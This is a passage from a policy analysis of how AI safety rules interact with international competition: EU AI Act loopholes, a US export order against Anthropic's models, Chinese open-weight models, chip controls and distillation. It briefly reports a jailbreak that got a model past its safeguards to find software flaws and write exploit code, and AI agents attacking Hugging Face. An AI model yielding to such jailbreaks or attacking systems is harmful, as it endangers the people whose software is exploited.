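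The prediction is less accurate for companies. Most American frontier developers signed the Code even though their government disliked EU regulation, because they wanted to sell in Europe. The EU can secure this kind of compliance without Washington's approval, as long as Washington does not forbid it. The American and Chinese governments did forbid their airlines to comply when the EU tried to charge them for carbon. Neither government seems to have done the same over the AI Act so far, possibly because the Act has cost their companies very little.

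### Ways round the Act

Yew and colleagues study what they call avoision, conduct that obeys the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. In one of their older examples, seed companies responded to EU rules on genetically modified crops by creating new varieties with radiation and chemicals, which the rules did not cover.

An AI company might try to avoid the EU AI Act in several ways. It could run its system outside the EU and have an employee there read the output, make the decision and send only that decision to the EU, so that arguably no AI output enters the EU. It could present commercial work as scientific research, which the Act exempts. Or it could publish a model under an open licence but leave out so much that hardly anyone else can use it.

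A developer could also train its models abroad to avoid European copyright law, which generally applies only within Europe. Lancieri and colleagues compare this with Google Books. Google scanned the books in the United States, where the courts accepted its fair-use defence, and then offered the service to Europeans. Another of the Act's recitals is meant to prevent this kind of avoidance. It states that every provider on the EU market should respect EU copyright wherever it trains its models. Lancieri and colleagues consider the legal question open.

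The threshold for systemic risk may be the easiest part of the Act to get round. Ansari cites research on models that reach high capability with less training, for example by reusing parts of existing models or by computing more when they answer a question. An ability that takes 10^26 training operations in one design might take only 10^24 in another, which is a tenth of the EU's threshold. Many companies would choose such a design simply because it is cheaper. The Commission could still designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, but only if it knew about the model.

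So far these are mostly predictions. Yew and colleagues concede that little avoidance had been documented when they wrote in 2025, and they rely on precedents from other fields. The incentive also varies widely between companies. They cite estimates that compliance can cost as much as €400,000, or add up to 17% to development costs. A €400,000 bill could decide what a start-up does, but it is trivial for a company that spends hundreds of millions on a single model. A frontier developer would have a stronger reason to restructure if the EU imposed a long delay.

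### Whether the Act helps Chinese developers

The opposite complaint is that the Act works, but only against Western companies. *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China*, from the Washington think tank ITIF, argues that European rules take engineers and money away from American firms while their Chinese competitors have no comparable burden at home. Meta spent 590,000 engineering hours complying with the Digital Markets Act. American companies have paid 83% of all fines under the EU's privacy law but account for only 10% of the EU's imports of information and communications services. The Chinese share of the world market for language models rose from 3% to 13% in the two months after DeepSeek released R1.

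None of these figures measures the AI Act's effects. The hours and the fines come from other laws, and the jump in market share happened in early 2025, before the Act's duties on general-purpose models began. ITIF itself reports that the largest gains were in developing countries, where EU rules don't apply. Price is a simpler explanation for the gains. The claim that Chinese developers have no comparable burden is also too strong, because China has its own rules on chatbots.

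ITIF has a better case on enforcement. OpenAI and Anthropic are answering the Commission's questions because they have European customers and disclosed their own incidents. A company with no European office and little European revenue has much less to lose by ignoring a request, and a Chinese court is unlikely to collect an EU fine for the Commission. But this advantage comes more from having little presence in Europe than from nationality. TikTok, which is Chinese-owned and has its European headquarters in Dublin, received a €530 million privacy fine in May 2025, partly for sending Europeans' data to China. A Chinese developer that wanted large European contracts, and had a sales office and data centres there to support them, would be about as exposed to enforcement as an American one.

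## Kimi K3 and conditions on access to the American market

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep its two newest models from foreigners, and Anthropic withdrew them from everyone for 19 days. Two weeks after they returned, the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models. Moonshot published the model's weights on 27 July. The US government had shown that it could take an American model off the market in an evening, but it has no comparable power over a Chinese model that anyone can download.

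### The order against Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to selected partners for defending computer systems. On the evening of 12 June, the US government told Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the country, including the company's own employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

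The cause was a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. Amazon researchers had found one that led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that older models, including Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws in the company's tests. Anthropic had a strong incentive to play down the jailbreak, but if its tests were sound, the order denied foreigners an ability they could already get from a Chinese developer. The leakage rate for that ability could then have been close to 1.

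The legal basis was thin. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which confidentially tells a company that it now needs a licence to export something. The letter covered foreigners of every nationality, but the regulation it cited concerns military-intelligence users in a few countries, such as China and Russia. The letter also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

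The main legal doubt is whether answering a prompt counts as an export. American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. But someone who uses Fable 5 never sees its weights or code, and Harvard Law Review considers it a stretch to call the exchange a release. A legal-technology company sued the government on 23 June, partly on this ground. S&P Global (2026) reports that in July the head of the export-control bureau told Congress that no other agency had reviewed the order and that none needed to.

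The government lifted the order in stages. On 26 June it allowed a list of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes the commerce secretary's finding that safeguards were adequate for "certain trusted partners". The controls on both models ended on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also refused harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable new models, along with staff and computing power for joint research. Moonshot had made no such promises, and the government had no obvious way to make it do so.

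### Whether users switched

The best data on switching come from OpenRouter, a marketplace through which software developers use many companies' models. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) found that Anthropic's share of OpenRouter traffic fell from 20.7% in the week of Fable 5's release to 17.6% in the last week of June. The share of GLM models, made by the Chinese developer Zhipu, rose from almost nothing to 6.7%. The study concludes that GLM took most of the share Anthropic lost.

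That conclusion is too strong. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, four days after the order, and a cheap new model would have gained users anyway. GLM also gained twice as much as Anthropic lost. The baseline exaggerates Anthropic's loss, because it is the week in which developers were trying out Fable 5. Between the week before that and the last week of June, during the suspension, Anthropic's share of OpenRouter traffic fell from 19.1% to 17.6%. But total traffic grew from about 24 trillion tokens to 32 trillion, so Anthropic's own traffic rose from roughly 4.6 trillion to 5.6 trillion.

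Few businesses could have come to depend on a model that had been on sale for three days. Customers could also keep using Anthropic's older models, which the order did not cover, or move to OpenAI, whose share rose by 1.1 percentage points between the same two weeks. The episode is therefore weak evidence of what customers would do if a law held back every American developer for months.

Many users were already moving to Chinese models. In the week before the order, the four most-used models on OpenRouter were all Chinese, according to Fortune (2026). The AI start-up Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek that June, and its chief executive gave cost as the reason (许, *便宜又能打！美国企业越来越爱用中国AI，OpenRouter平台占比一度达到46%*).

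### How far Chinese models trail

Estimates of America's capability lead differ because testers compare different models on different tasks. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into one index. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports CAISI's finding on DeepSeek's main spring model. Britain's AI Security Institute has measured hacking ability, according to Clark's *Import AI 465* (2026). Stanford University's AI Index compares scores rather than dates, according to Caixin Global (2026).

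| Tester | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| AI Security Institute | Two Chinese open-weight models and closed models, hacking tasks only | 4 to 7 months |
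| Stanford | Top Chinese and American models, 2026 report | 2.7% in performance |

The Stanford figure is consistent with the others, because two models can be months apart and still score almost the same on a test if its scores rise slowly. The spread between four months and eight is harder to reconcile, and it matters a good deal for judging how long a law could safely delay a release.

Kimi K3 made the American lead over China look smaller. In May, Anthropic's chief executive had put China six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Ten weeks later, K3 rivalled the best American models on important benchmarks, as Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) points out. The two claims concern different abilities, however. K3 was much weaker at exploiting software flaws than at ordinary programming, and The Decoder reports that it trailed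 American models by a wide margin at exploiting flaws. CAISI's estimate of K3's hacking ability came from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, so NIST, which houses CAISI, gives it a wider margin of error than the estimates for other models.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) acknowledges that the model trails Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall. On DeepSWE, a programming test, it scored 67.5 to Fable 5's 70. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, it scored 43.5 without tools, behind both Fable 5 at 53.3 and Anthropic's previous flagship, Opus 4.8, at 49.8. The commentator Zvi, in *On Kimi K3*, thinks that K3 does better on benchmarks than in practice, and notes that a preliminary score on Epoch AI's index puts it exactly on the existing Chinese trend. That evidence suggests K3 was a large step, but in line with earlier Chinese progress.

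Even so, the trend leaves little room for a compulsory delay. Customers waiting for a delayed American model compare the foreign one with whatever the American company still sells. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that K3 ranks above Opus 4.8 in a general test of text answers and costs 40% less. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, and Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July. If a law had held Fable 5 back for much more than five weeks, Anthropic's best model on sale would have ranked below a cheaper Chinese one on that test. Five weeks is much shorter than the headline figure of seven months, although the margin would have been wider for customers who needed the abilities where K3 was weak, and both countries have released stronger models since.

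### Why customers leave before the lead does

Chinese models handled about 60% of the tokens that American companies used on OpenRouter in July 2026, according to eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026). In the first half of 2025 the figure was 4.5%. The United States appears to be losing badly to China on OpenRouter, even though it is supposedly seven months ahead in AI.

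The spending data in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) look quite different. They come from Ramp, which tracks its business customers' expenses. In July, 43.5% of businesses paid Anthropic and 39.7% paid OpenAI. Among those that spent anything on AI, only 6.1% paid for the platforms that serve open-weight models, up from 4.5% in January, and some of those models are not Chinese.

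OpenRouter attracts developers who shop around, while large companies often buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI, and those purchases don't appear in its figures. Counting tokens also overstates a cheap model's share of spending. If a company sends 60% of its tokens to a model that costs a tenth as much as the alternative, it spends only 13% of its AI budget there. Ramp's data, by contrast, understate the use of downloadable models, since a business that runs one on its own computers pays no model supplier.

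OpenRouter's worldwide totals also need some caution. *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026), published by Chinese state media, reports that Chinese models processed 86.7 trillion tokens from 5 to 11 October and American models processed 19 trillion. OpenRouter's total that week was 172 trillion, so more than a third of the traffic is in neither figure.

Price explains much of the shift, although K3 itself is not especially cheap. The Decoder gives the average cost of completing one task on a standard set of tests:

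| Model | Developer's country | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | United States | $1.80 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | United States | $1.04 |
| Kimi K3 | China | $0.94 |
| GLM-5.2 | China | $0.32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | $0.04 |

K3's list price for output is half of GPT-5.6 Sol's, but the saving per task is only about 10%. The large savings come from models well behind the frontier, which are good enough for much office work. Nolan reports that Fable 5, then the most advanced model on the market, made up just 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic. The capability lead protects sales for the most demanding work much more than it protects other sales, because a buyer sorting invoices gains nothing from a model that can also do research.

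This complicates any estimate of competitive leakage. Lindy left because of price when no new safety rule was in force, so a later law could not have caused that loss. If an American lab blamed regulation for all its lost customers, it would be counting many it would have lost anyway. But a customer who has already connected its software to a Chinese model can move the rest of its work there within hours. Earlier switching may therefore raise s, the share of customers who go abroad once every home developer must wait, and so make a future delay more harmful to American labs.

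A government worried about who first builds AI that can automate research would look at how many months separate American and foreign developers. If it were worried about the income that pays for American safety work, or about which models its hospitals use, it would look at which developers customers choose.

### American rules that could reach a Chinese developer

No American law imposes a general safety test on foreign models. Several laws cover parts of the problem, most of them by regulating American companies.

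| Rule | Who must comply | Sanction |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Up to $1 million per violation, but only for developers with revenue above $500 million |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers whose models operate in New York | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| Bans on government devices | Officials and some contractors | Discipline or loss of a contract |
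| The TikTok law | App stores and hosting companies | Up to $5,000 per user |
| Rule on Chinese software in cars | Carmakers and importers | A ban on selling the car, and fines |

Neither state law exempts foreign companies. SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the computing power it has used, wherever it is, and making a model available for others to copy counts as deploying it. The computing thresholds are a bigger obstacle to covering foreign companies than their nationality. Training DeepSeek's V3 took about a thirtieth of the computing power that California requires. K3 is much larger, but for each token it uses only 16 of its 896 "experts", the sub-networks that hold most of its parameters, which suggests 50 to 100 billion active parameters. The rule of thumb applied earlier to V3 then implies that Moonshot would have needed more than 160 trillion training tokens to cross California's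 threshold, and it probably used far fewer.

The $500 million revenue threshold excludes other companies. Nolan reports that DeepSeek took in only about $71 million in the first seven months of 2026. Affiliates' revenue counts, so Alibaba and ByteDance would easily meet the threshold. California's attorney general could sue either of them over a frontier model offered to Californians, and both do enough business abroad to take a lawsuit seriously. A start-up with no American office or bank account could ignore a $1 million fine.

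Bans on government devices are the easiest to enforce because the government owns them. Texas banned DeepSeek from state phones and computers in January 2025, and other states followed. The defence authorisation law for 2026 requires the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems and bars contractors from using it in their work for the department. These rules give Chinese developers reason to worry about public contracts, but they affect a small part of the market. A ban that names an app can also fail to cover an American product that uses the same model. For example, the legal software company Harvey built its Tenet model on K3, and a state lawyer using Tenet might not know this.

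The TikTok law of 2024 carries the most severe penalty. It bars app stores and hosting companies from distributing or maintaining an app controlled by a company in China, once the law names that company or the president designates the app. Apple could be fined $5 billion for distributing a banned app with a million American users. Apple and Google removed TikTok as soon as the law took effect in January 2025. They restored it the next month, after the government assured them that it would not enforce the law, and TikTok stayed available until its owner, ByteDance, moved the American business into a joint venture a year later. A penalty on app stores therefore works quickly if the president is willing to enforce it.

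A chatbot may fall outside this law in any case. Apart from ByteDance's apps, which Congress named, the law covers services where users view content that other users have posted. Someone who asks DeepSeek for a recipe sees only DeepSeek's answer.

The Commerce Department's January 2025 car rule is closer to a true market-access condition. From the 2027 model year, it bars passenger cars whose software for connectivity or automated driving comes from a company with Chinese or Russian ties. The carmaker must declare that it complies. Washington doesn't have to enforce the rule against a software firm in Shenzhen, because Ford or Toyota will drop the firm as a supplier.

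Commerce wrote that rule under an executive order on foreign technology, and it could try something similar for Chinese AI without waiting for Congress. It would face at least one legal problem, because the emergency-powers statute behind the order forbids controls on "informational materials", as Harvard Law Review points out. In 2020, courts blocked an attempt to ban TikTok partly on this ground, and a developer's published weights might also count as informational materials.

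Two bills from the Congress that ends in January 2027 would go further. The No Adversarial AI Act would generally keep AI from China and other rival states out of federal agencies. A bill by Senator Josh Hawley would ban imports of Chinese AI technology, with prison sentences of up to 20 years. Critics warned that it could make downloading DeepSeek a crime. Hawley's approach would at least reach people who download the weights, but it would also require the government to police what people keep on their hard drives.

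### What published weights leave to regulate

Most of these tools depend on the foreign company having an ongoing role, such as answering prompts or updating an app. Once Moonshot had published K3's weights, others could run the model without it. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, found seven companies already offering the model through OpenRouter on the day of publication. Their copies would keep working if the United States barred Moonshot. A recall order of the kind the EU can issue would have the same weakness. The American government also faces this problem with its own exports. Reddie notes that open-weight models have so far escaped export controls because nobody can contain them after publication.

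K3 is so large that regulators could restrict access to it through the companies that host it. Its weights take up 1.56 terabytes, and Moonshot AI recommends running it on 64 or more AI chips. A start-up can download the files for free but will usually pay a cloud company to run them. A law could forbid American hosts from offering a foreign frontier model until it had passed the same tests as domestic ones. The hosts have assets and customers in the United States, so ordinary fines would work. The hosts could also add filters like the ones Anthropic uses. Such a rule would not stop people from using smaller Chinese models, which run on a single good computer and don't need a host.

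Moonshot's licence may provide more leverage. It requires any hosting business with annual revenue above $20 million to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. In August Moonshot was in talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google and wanted up to 30% of what they earned from K3, according to a report that Nolan summarises. If it signed such deals, Moonshot would have a steady American income to lose, and any condition the government placed on the three cloud companies would affect Moonshot's decisions about its next model. For K3 itself, the government would have to rely on the hosts.

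Testing does not require Moonshot's cooperation, because anyone with enough chips can test published weights. Britain's institute planned to test K3 as soon as its weights came out. A regulator testing a closed Chinese model would depend on the access the developer chose to give. CAISI could test each large open-weight model once and publish the result, so that each host would not have to repeat the work.

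A government could also regulate the businesses that use a model. A bank or hospital must satisfy its own regulators whichever country its software comes from. But Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* gives a reason to regulate the developer too. It describes a game-theoretic model, built with the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Hoda Heidari, in which one company develops a general-purpose AI, a second adapts it for a particular market, and each decides how much to spend on safety. If the law sets only a weak standard, and only for the second company, the developer may cut its spending by more than the second company adds, making the product less safe than it would be with no rule. When suitable standards bind both companies, each can invest knowing that the other must too.

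The United States cannot easily impose the second arrangement on Moonshot. The backfire might be mild in this case, because a developer with customers all over the world has little reason to adjust its safety spending to one country's rules for hospitals, but it would have just as little reason to improve its safety.

None of these duties would stop a capable attacker. Someone with stolen or rented chips in another country can run K3 without a host's filters and retrain it to remove its refusals. Duties on hosts and businesses are suited to preventing harms to ordinary customers, such as bad medical advice or leaked records. They would mostly just make it less convenient to use K3 for weapons or large cyberattacks.

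### The cost of keeping Chinese models out

A complete ban would protect American developers from Chinese competition at home but raise costs for their customers. Lindy expected its move to DeepSeek to save millions of dollars within months. Thomson Reuters replaced Claude for some document review with a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Harvey says that Tenet outperformed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on complex legal tasks, so a ban could leave its customers with a worse and more expensive product. Companies that run open-weight models themselves also keep control of their data, and they would lose that control if they had to return to a closed service.

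Besides lower prices, researchers would lose access to model weights, which they need to study how a model works inside or how easily someone can strip out its safeguards. Chinese labs led in both the size and ability of open models for nearly all of 2026 up to August, according to figures from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face that Nolan cites. American labs such as Meta and Thinking Machines also publish weights, but their models have generally not matched K3's scale. Defenders against cyberattacks would lose tools as well. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face fought off an attack by OpenAI's agents in July partly with open-weight models.

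Admitting any model that passed the tests would largely avoid this problem. It would also put Chinese and American developers under the same rule in the United States, as a level-playing-field mandate requires. The weakness of this approach is delay. If the tests took three months, American users would get K3 three months after everyone else.

Banning K3 from the American market or setting conditions on its access would change nothing in Brazil or Indonesia, where buyers could choose K3 while an American model was still being tested. Chinese models were already popular in developing countries because of their price. Losing American customers would not necessarily slow Moonshot down either. Three days after it unveiled K3, the company stopped taking new subscriptions because it had run out of computing power, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*.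 Other customers would have used any capacity that Americans gave up.

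## Controls on chips and model outputs

A national law can also restrict what foreign rivals depend on. Chinese AI developers depend on advanced chips, the best of which American companies design, and they may depend on American models too. The United States controls exports of the chips but has hardly begun to control distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs to copy part of its ability. If either restriction slows Chinese developers, an American safety law could hold American developers back for longer before their customers had a better Chinese model to switch to.

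### How American law follows a chip made in Taiwan

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, decides which chips need a licence to be sold to China. Its main measure multiplies the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Chips are controlled at a score of 4,800 or more. Nvidia's H200 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800.

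Nvidia designs the H200 in California, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes it, and an ordinary export law would not cover a shipment from Taiwan to Shanghai. The foreign direct product rule can cover it, because the rule extends American export law to foreign-made goods produced directly from certain American technology or software, or in a factory whose major equipment was itself made that way. Every leading chip factory uses American machines, so TSMC would also need a licence to make an equally powerful chip for a Chinese designer. TSMC complies because it cannot replace its American suppliers. The EU has no comparable leverage over a Chinese AI developer with no office in Europe.

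### From the 2022 controls to the H200 sales

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | New licence requirement for the most advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools going to China |
| October 2023 | Tighter limits, aimed partly at chips Nvidia had designed to stay within the 2022 rule |
| April 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia made for China after 2023 |
| August 2025 | H20 sales resume, with 15% of the revenue going to the US government |
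| December 2025 | President Trump announces H200 sales to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the government |
| January 2026 | BIS starts to review applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case |
| November 2026 | New controls on data centres that serve Chinese companies, and on chips going to five more countries |

The H200 decision followed Trump's October 2025 summit with Xi Jinping, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). It was a large concession because the H200 is only one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips and scores more than three times the level at which controls begin.

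Beijing was wary of buying the chips that Washington was willing to sell. In 2025 Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors in the H20 and discouraged companies from ordering it. Reuters reported in January 2026 that Chinese customs had stopped admitting H200s, though Beijing then approved purchases by some large companies. Nvidia has since stopped selling licensed H200s, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The company has told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it still earned $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips.

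### How short of computing power China is

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the large AI clusters it could identify, and China about 15%. The estimate assigns chips to the country where they are located, so China's share leaves out chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia. It probably also leaves out some chips that smugglers brought into China.

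Chinese factories cannot soon replace the chips that export controls block. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper arguing for stricter controls, cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The percentage would halve if Nvidia's output doubled and Huawei's stayed the same. All Chinese chipmakers, including Huawei, lack the most advanced lithography machines, which print the patterns on a chip, and struggle to make enough high-bandwidth memory.

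Chinese developers say much the same. Anthropic reports that leading labs name scarce computing power as a chief constraint and blame export controls for it. It also quotes a cloud executive who called the effect of getting the controlled chips "huge, really huge". These complaints are more believable because they contradict the Chinese government's line that the controls are futile, though executives who trail the Americans have a reason to blame something outside their control. Moonshot also ran short of computing power after it unveiled Kimi K3, which fits the complaints, though American companies ration their capacity too.

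Smuggling eases the shortage that the controls are meant to create. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), a newsletter from the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. At around 1.5 kilowatts for each chip and its supporting equipment, that is roughly a million chips.

Their public evidence comes from trade statistics. Taiwan records where it ships a server, whereas China records where the server was made, so China counts a Taiwanese server that passes through Malaysia as an import from Taiwan, but Taiwan doesn't count it as an export to China. China reports 75 times as much server trade between the two as Taiwan does. Prices suggest that much of this trade is in AI servers rather than ordinary servers, which are legal. Servers from Malaysia and Indonesia average $350,000 to $450,000 each, about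 the price of an AI server. Nanos and colleagues estimate that these statistics show at least $11 billion of trade in 2026. At $400,000 a server and eight chips in each, that would be around 220,000 chips, well short of a million, so the larger estimate rests mostly on private data that the firm sells.

Few people now dispute that the smuggling is substantial. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters in May 2025 that there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted. But on 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that Nvidia itself had complied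 with the law.

This evidence does not show how far ahead the United States would be without controls. Economists studying the carbon price could compare factories that paid it with similar factories that did not, but there is no second China without controls to use as a comparison. The American lead has averaged about seven months, which is consistent with the controls having prevented parity or having made little difference.

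### Rented chips and American-run data centres

Until November 2026, American law covered the sale of chips but not their remote use. Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on controlled chips in Southeast Asian data centres, according to a Financial Times report that Anthropic cites. This requires no smuggling, because the chips stay in Malaysia and the companies transfer the finished models over the internet.

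BIS (2026) describes the rule it issued that month as a way to stop such arrangements from getting round existing controls. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a seller needs a licence, anywhere in the world, if it knows that controlled chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or certain other countries. A Singapore subsidiary of ByteDance therefore counts as Chinese. The rule also covers a data centre that starts with local customers and later takes on a large Chinese one.

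The threshold is a combined score of 12 million, or about 760 H200s. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 2,048 chips that each score nearly the same as an H200, so its cluster would have scored almost three times the threshold. Data centres that work as one unit count together. An operator might still keep Chinese customers below the threshold at each of several unlinked sites, and a developer could then try to train across all of them, though this is slower and harder than training at one site. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence.

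The rule also requires a licence to send these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is headquartered in the United States. The effects were immediate. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturers to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, that banks froze loans for data centres there, and that some operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips.

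The exemption for American companies gives Washington a way to apply its rules abroad, which it has not used for AI safety. American cloud companies run data centres in dozens of countries and must obey American law in all of them. Congress could forbid them to host large training runs anywhere unless the developer accepted the same testing duties as an American developer. A Brazilian or Malaysian start-up that wanted to use the best chips for such a run would then have to do the same testing, even if its own country did not require it.

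Chip controls make the November rule harder to apply to Chinese developers, because the United States can't attach conditions to computing power that it refuses to supply. If a Chinese company trains in an American-run data centre, the operator can see roughly how much computing it uses and cut it off, which isn't possible if the company trains on Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. They present this as a loophole, and it is one if the aim is to keep a lead over China, but it might be the best arrangement available for enforcing a safety rule.

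### The three chip bills

Congress may soon write parts of this policy into law. House and Senate leaders agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The last lawmaker whose approval they needed gave it on 3 December, but the package had not yet passed.

Faisal reports that the AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would also restrict remote access and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. A president could then no longer approve Blackwell sales as part of a trade deal. This would make the controls more reliable but harder to exchange for Chinese concessions.

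The MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment by the Dutch firm ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and give their governments 150 days to align their own controls. Negotiators softened a ban on servicing machines already in China to a requirement that companies get American permission. ASML expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China, so matching the American controls could be costly for the Netherlands. The approach resembles the 1987 talks on bank capital, in which the United States also used its control over something allied companies needed to press their governments to match its rules.

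The Chip Security Act would address smuggling by having the Commerce Department require a way to check where exported chips are, such as inspections, statements by the buyer or a "ping". In a ping, a server at a known location sends the chip a signal, and the time the chip takes to reply limits how far away it can be. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that completes the round trip within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A chip registered in Singapore but moved to Shenzhen would be too far from a server in Singapore to reply that fast.

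The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Nvidia staff privately told one of the bill's sponsors that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). At the end of November, Nvidia announced that it would require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to run software that can track its processors for government audits, so the feasibility objection now looks weak.

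Weak drafting may matter more. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), writing as a layperson, sensibly criticizes the version a House committee passed in March. The bill lets the Commerce Department choose "periodic" inspections, and a smuggler who knows when the inspector is coming can return the chips beforehand. The bill also allows a year before any chip needs a tracking mechanism, which is long compared with a seven-month lead.

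Chow (2026) reports in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that the Chinese embassy in Washington condemned the plan in July as "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains.

### Copying the answers

To distil a model, a developer sends it a large number of prompts, saves the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. American companies generally forbid this in their terms of service, and Anthropic does not offer its models in China. In February 2026, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed most of the exchanges to MiniMax and about 150,000 to DeepSeek.

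Even at 5,000 tokens each, 16 million exchanges come to 80 billion tokens, about half of one percent of what DeepSeek used to train V3. Nobody could build a frontier model from that data alone, but developers use distilled answers mostly at the end of training, when a small amount of good material can greatly improve a pretrained model's reasoning or coding.

DeepSeek's experiments, published with its R1 model in January 2025, show how much a model can gain by learning from a stronger model's outputs. A mid-sized open model solved 47% of the problems on a hard mathematics contest when DeepSeek trained it by trial and error, and 72.6% when DeepSeek instead trained it on about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's worked solutions. That model was much smaller than R1, so the result doesn't show how much a frontier developer would gain by copying another. DeepSeek also cautioned that going beyond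 the current limits of AI might still take stronger base models and larger-scale trial and error.

Most of the other evidence comes from people with an interest in the issue. Anthropic cites a Chinese state-owned outlet that called distillation the "back door" that the country's labs depend on, and a former ByteDance researcher who described it as a shortcut. Anthropic competes with these labs, but it is citing admissions made by others.

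Moonshot's Kimi K3 offers a weak test of the theory that copying matters a lot. The model was much better at ordinary programming, which any customer can ask Claude to do, than at exploiting software flaws, where Chinese developers had fewer answers to copy. Copying could explain this gap, but so could Moonshot working harder on the skills customers pay for. Axios also later reported that a Chinese model was nearly as good at hacking.

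There is little law on distillation. In October, lawmakers from both parties proposed a bill that would have the federal standards agency write guidance on countering it (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). A House committee has unanimously approved a separate bill. Anthropic wants Congress to state clearly that distillation attacks are illegal and to help companies share information about them. A ban would have little direct effect on a developer in Beijing, but it might give the US government grounds to penalise the developer's American hosts or chip suppliers. Companies can also make copying less useful by showing only a summary of a model's reasoning, as OpenAI has done since 2024.

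### Whether a slower leader slows the follower

If Chinese progress depends partly on the American frontier, slowing the frontier would also slow China. A simple model with invented figures shows how much this could matter. Suppose the leader is seven months ahead and both countries make one month's progress every month. A law then halves the leader's speed for a year. The follower has less to copy as the lead shrinks, so its speed becomes (1 − d) + d × (lead ÷ 7), where the lead is measured in months and d is the share of the follower's progress that comes from copying when the leader is seven months ahead.

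| Dependence on the leader (d) | Follower's progress in the year | Lead after a year | Leakage rate |
|---|---|---|---|
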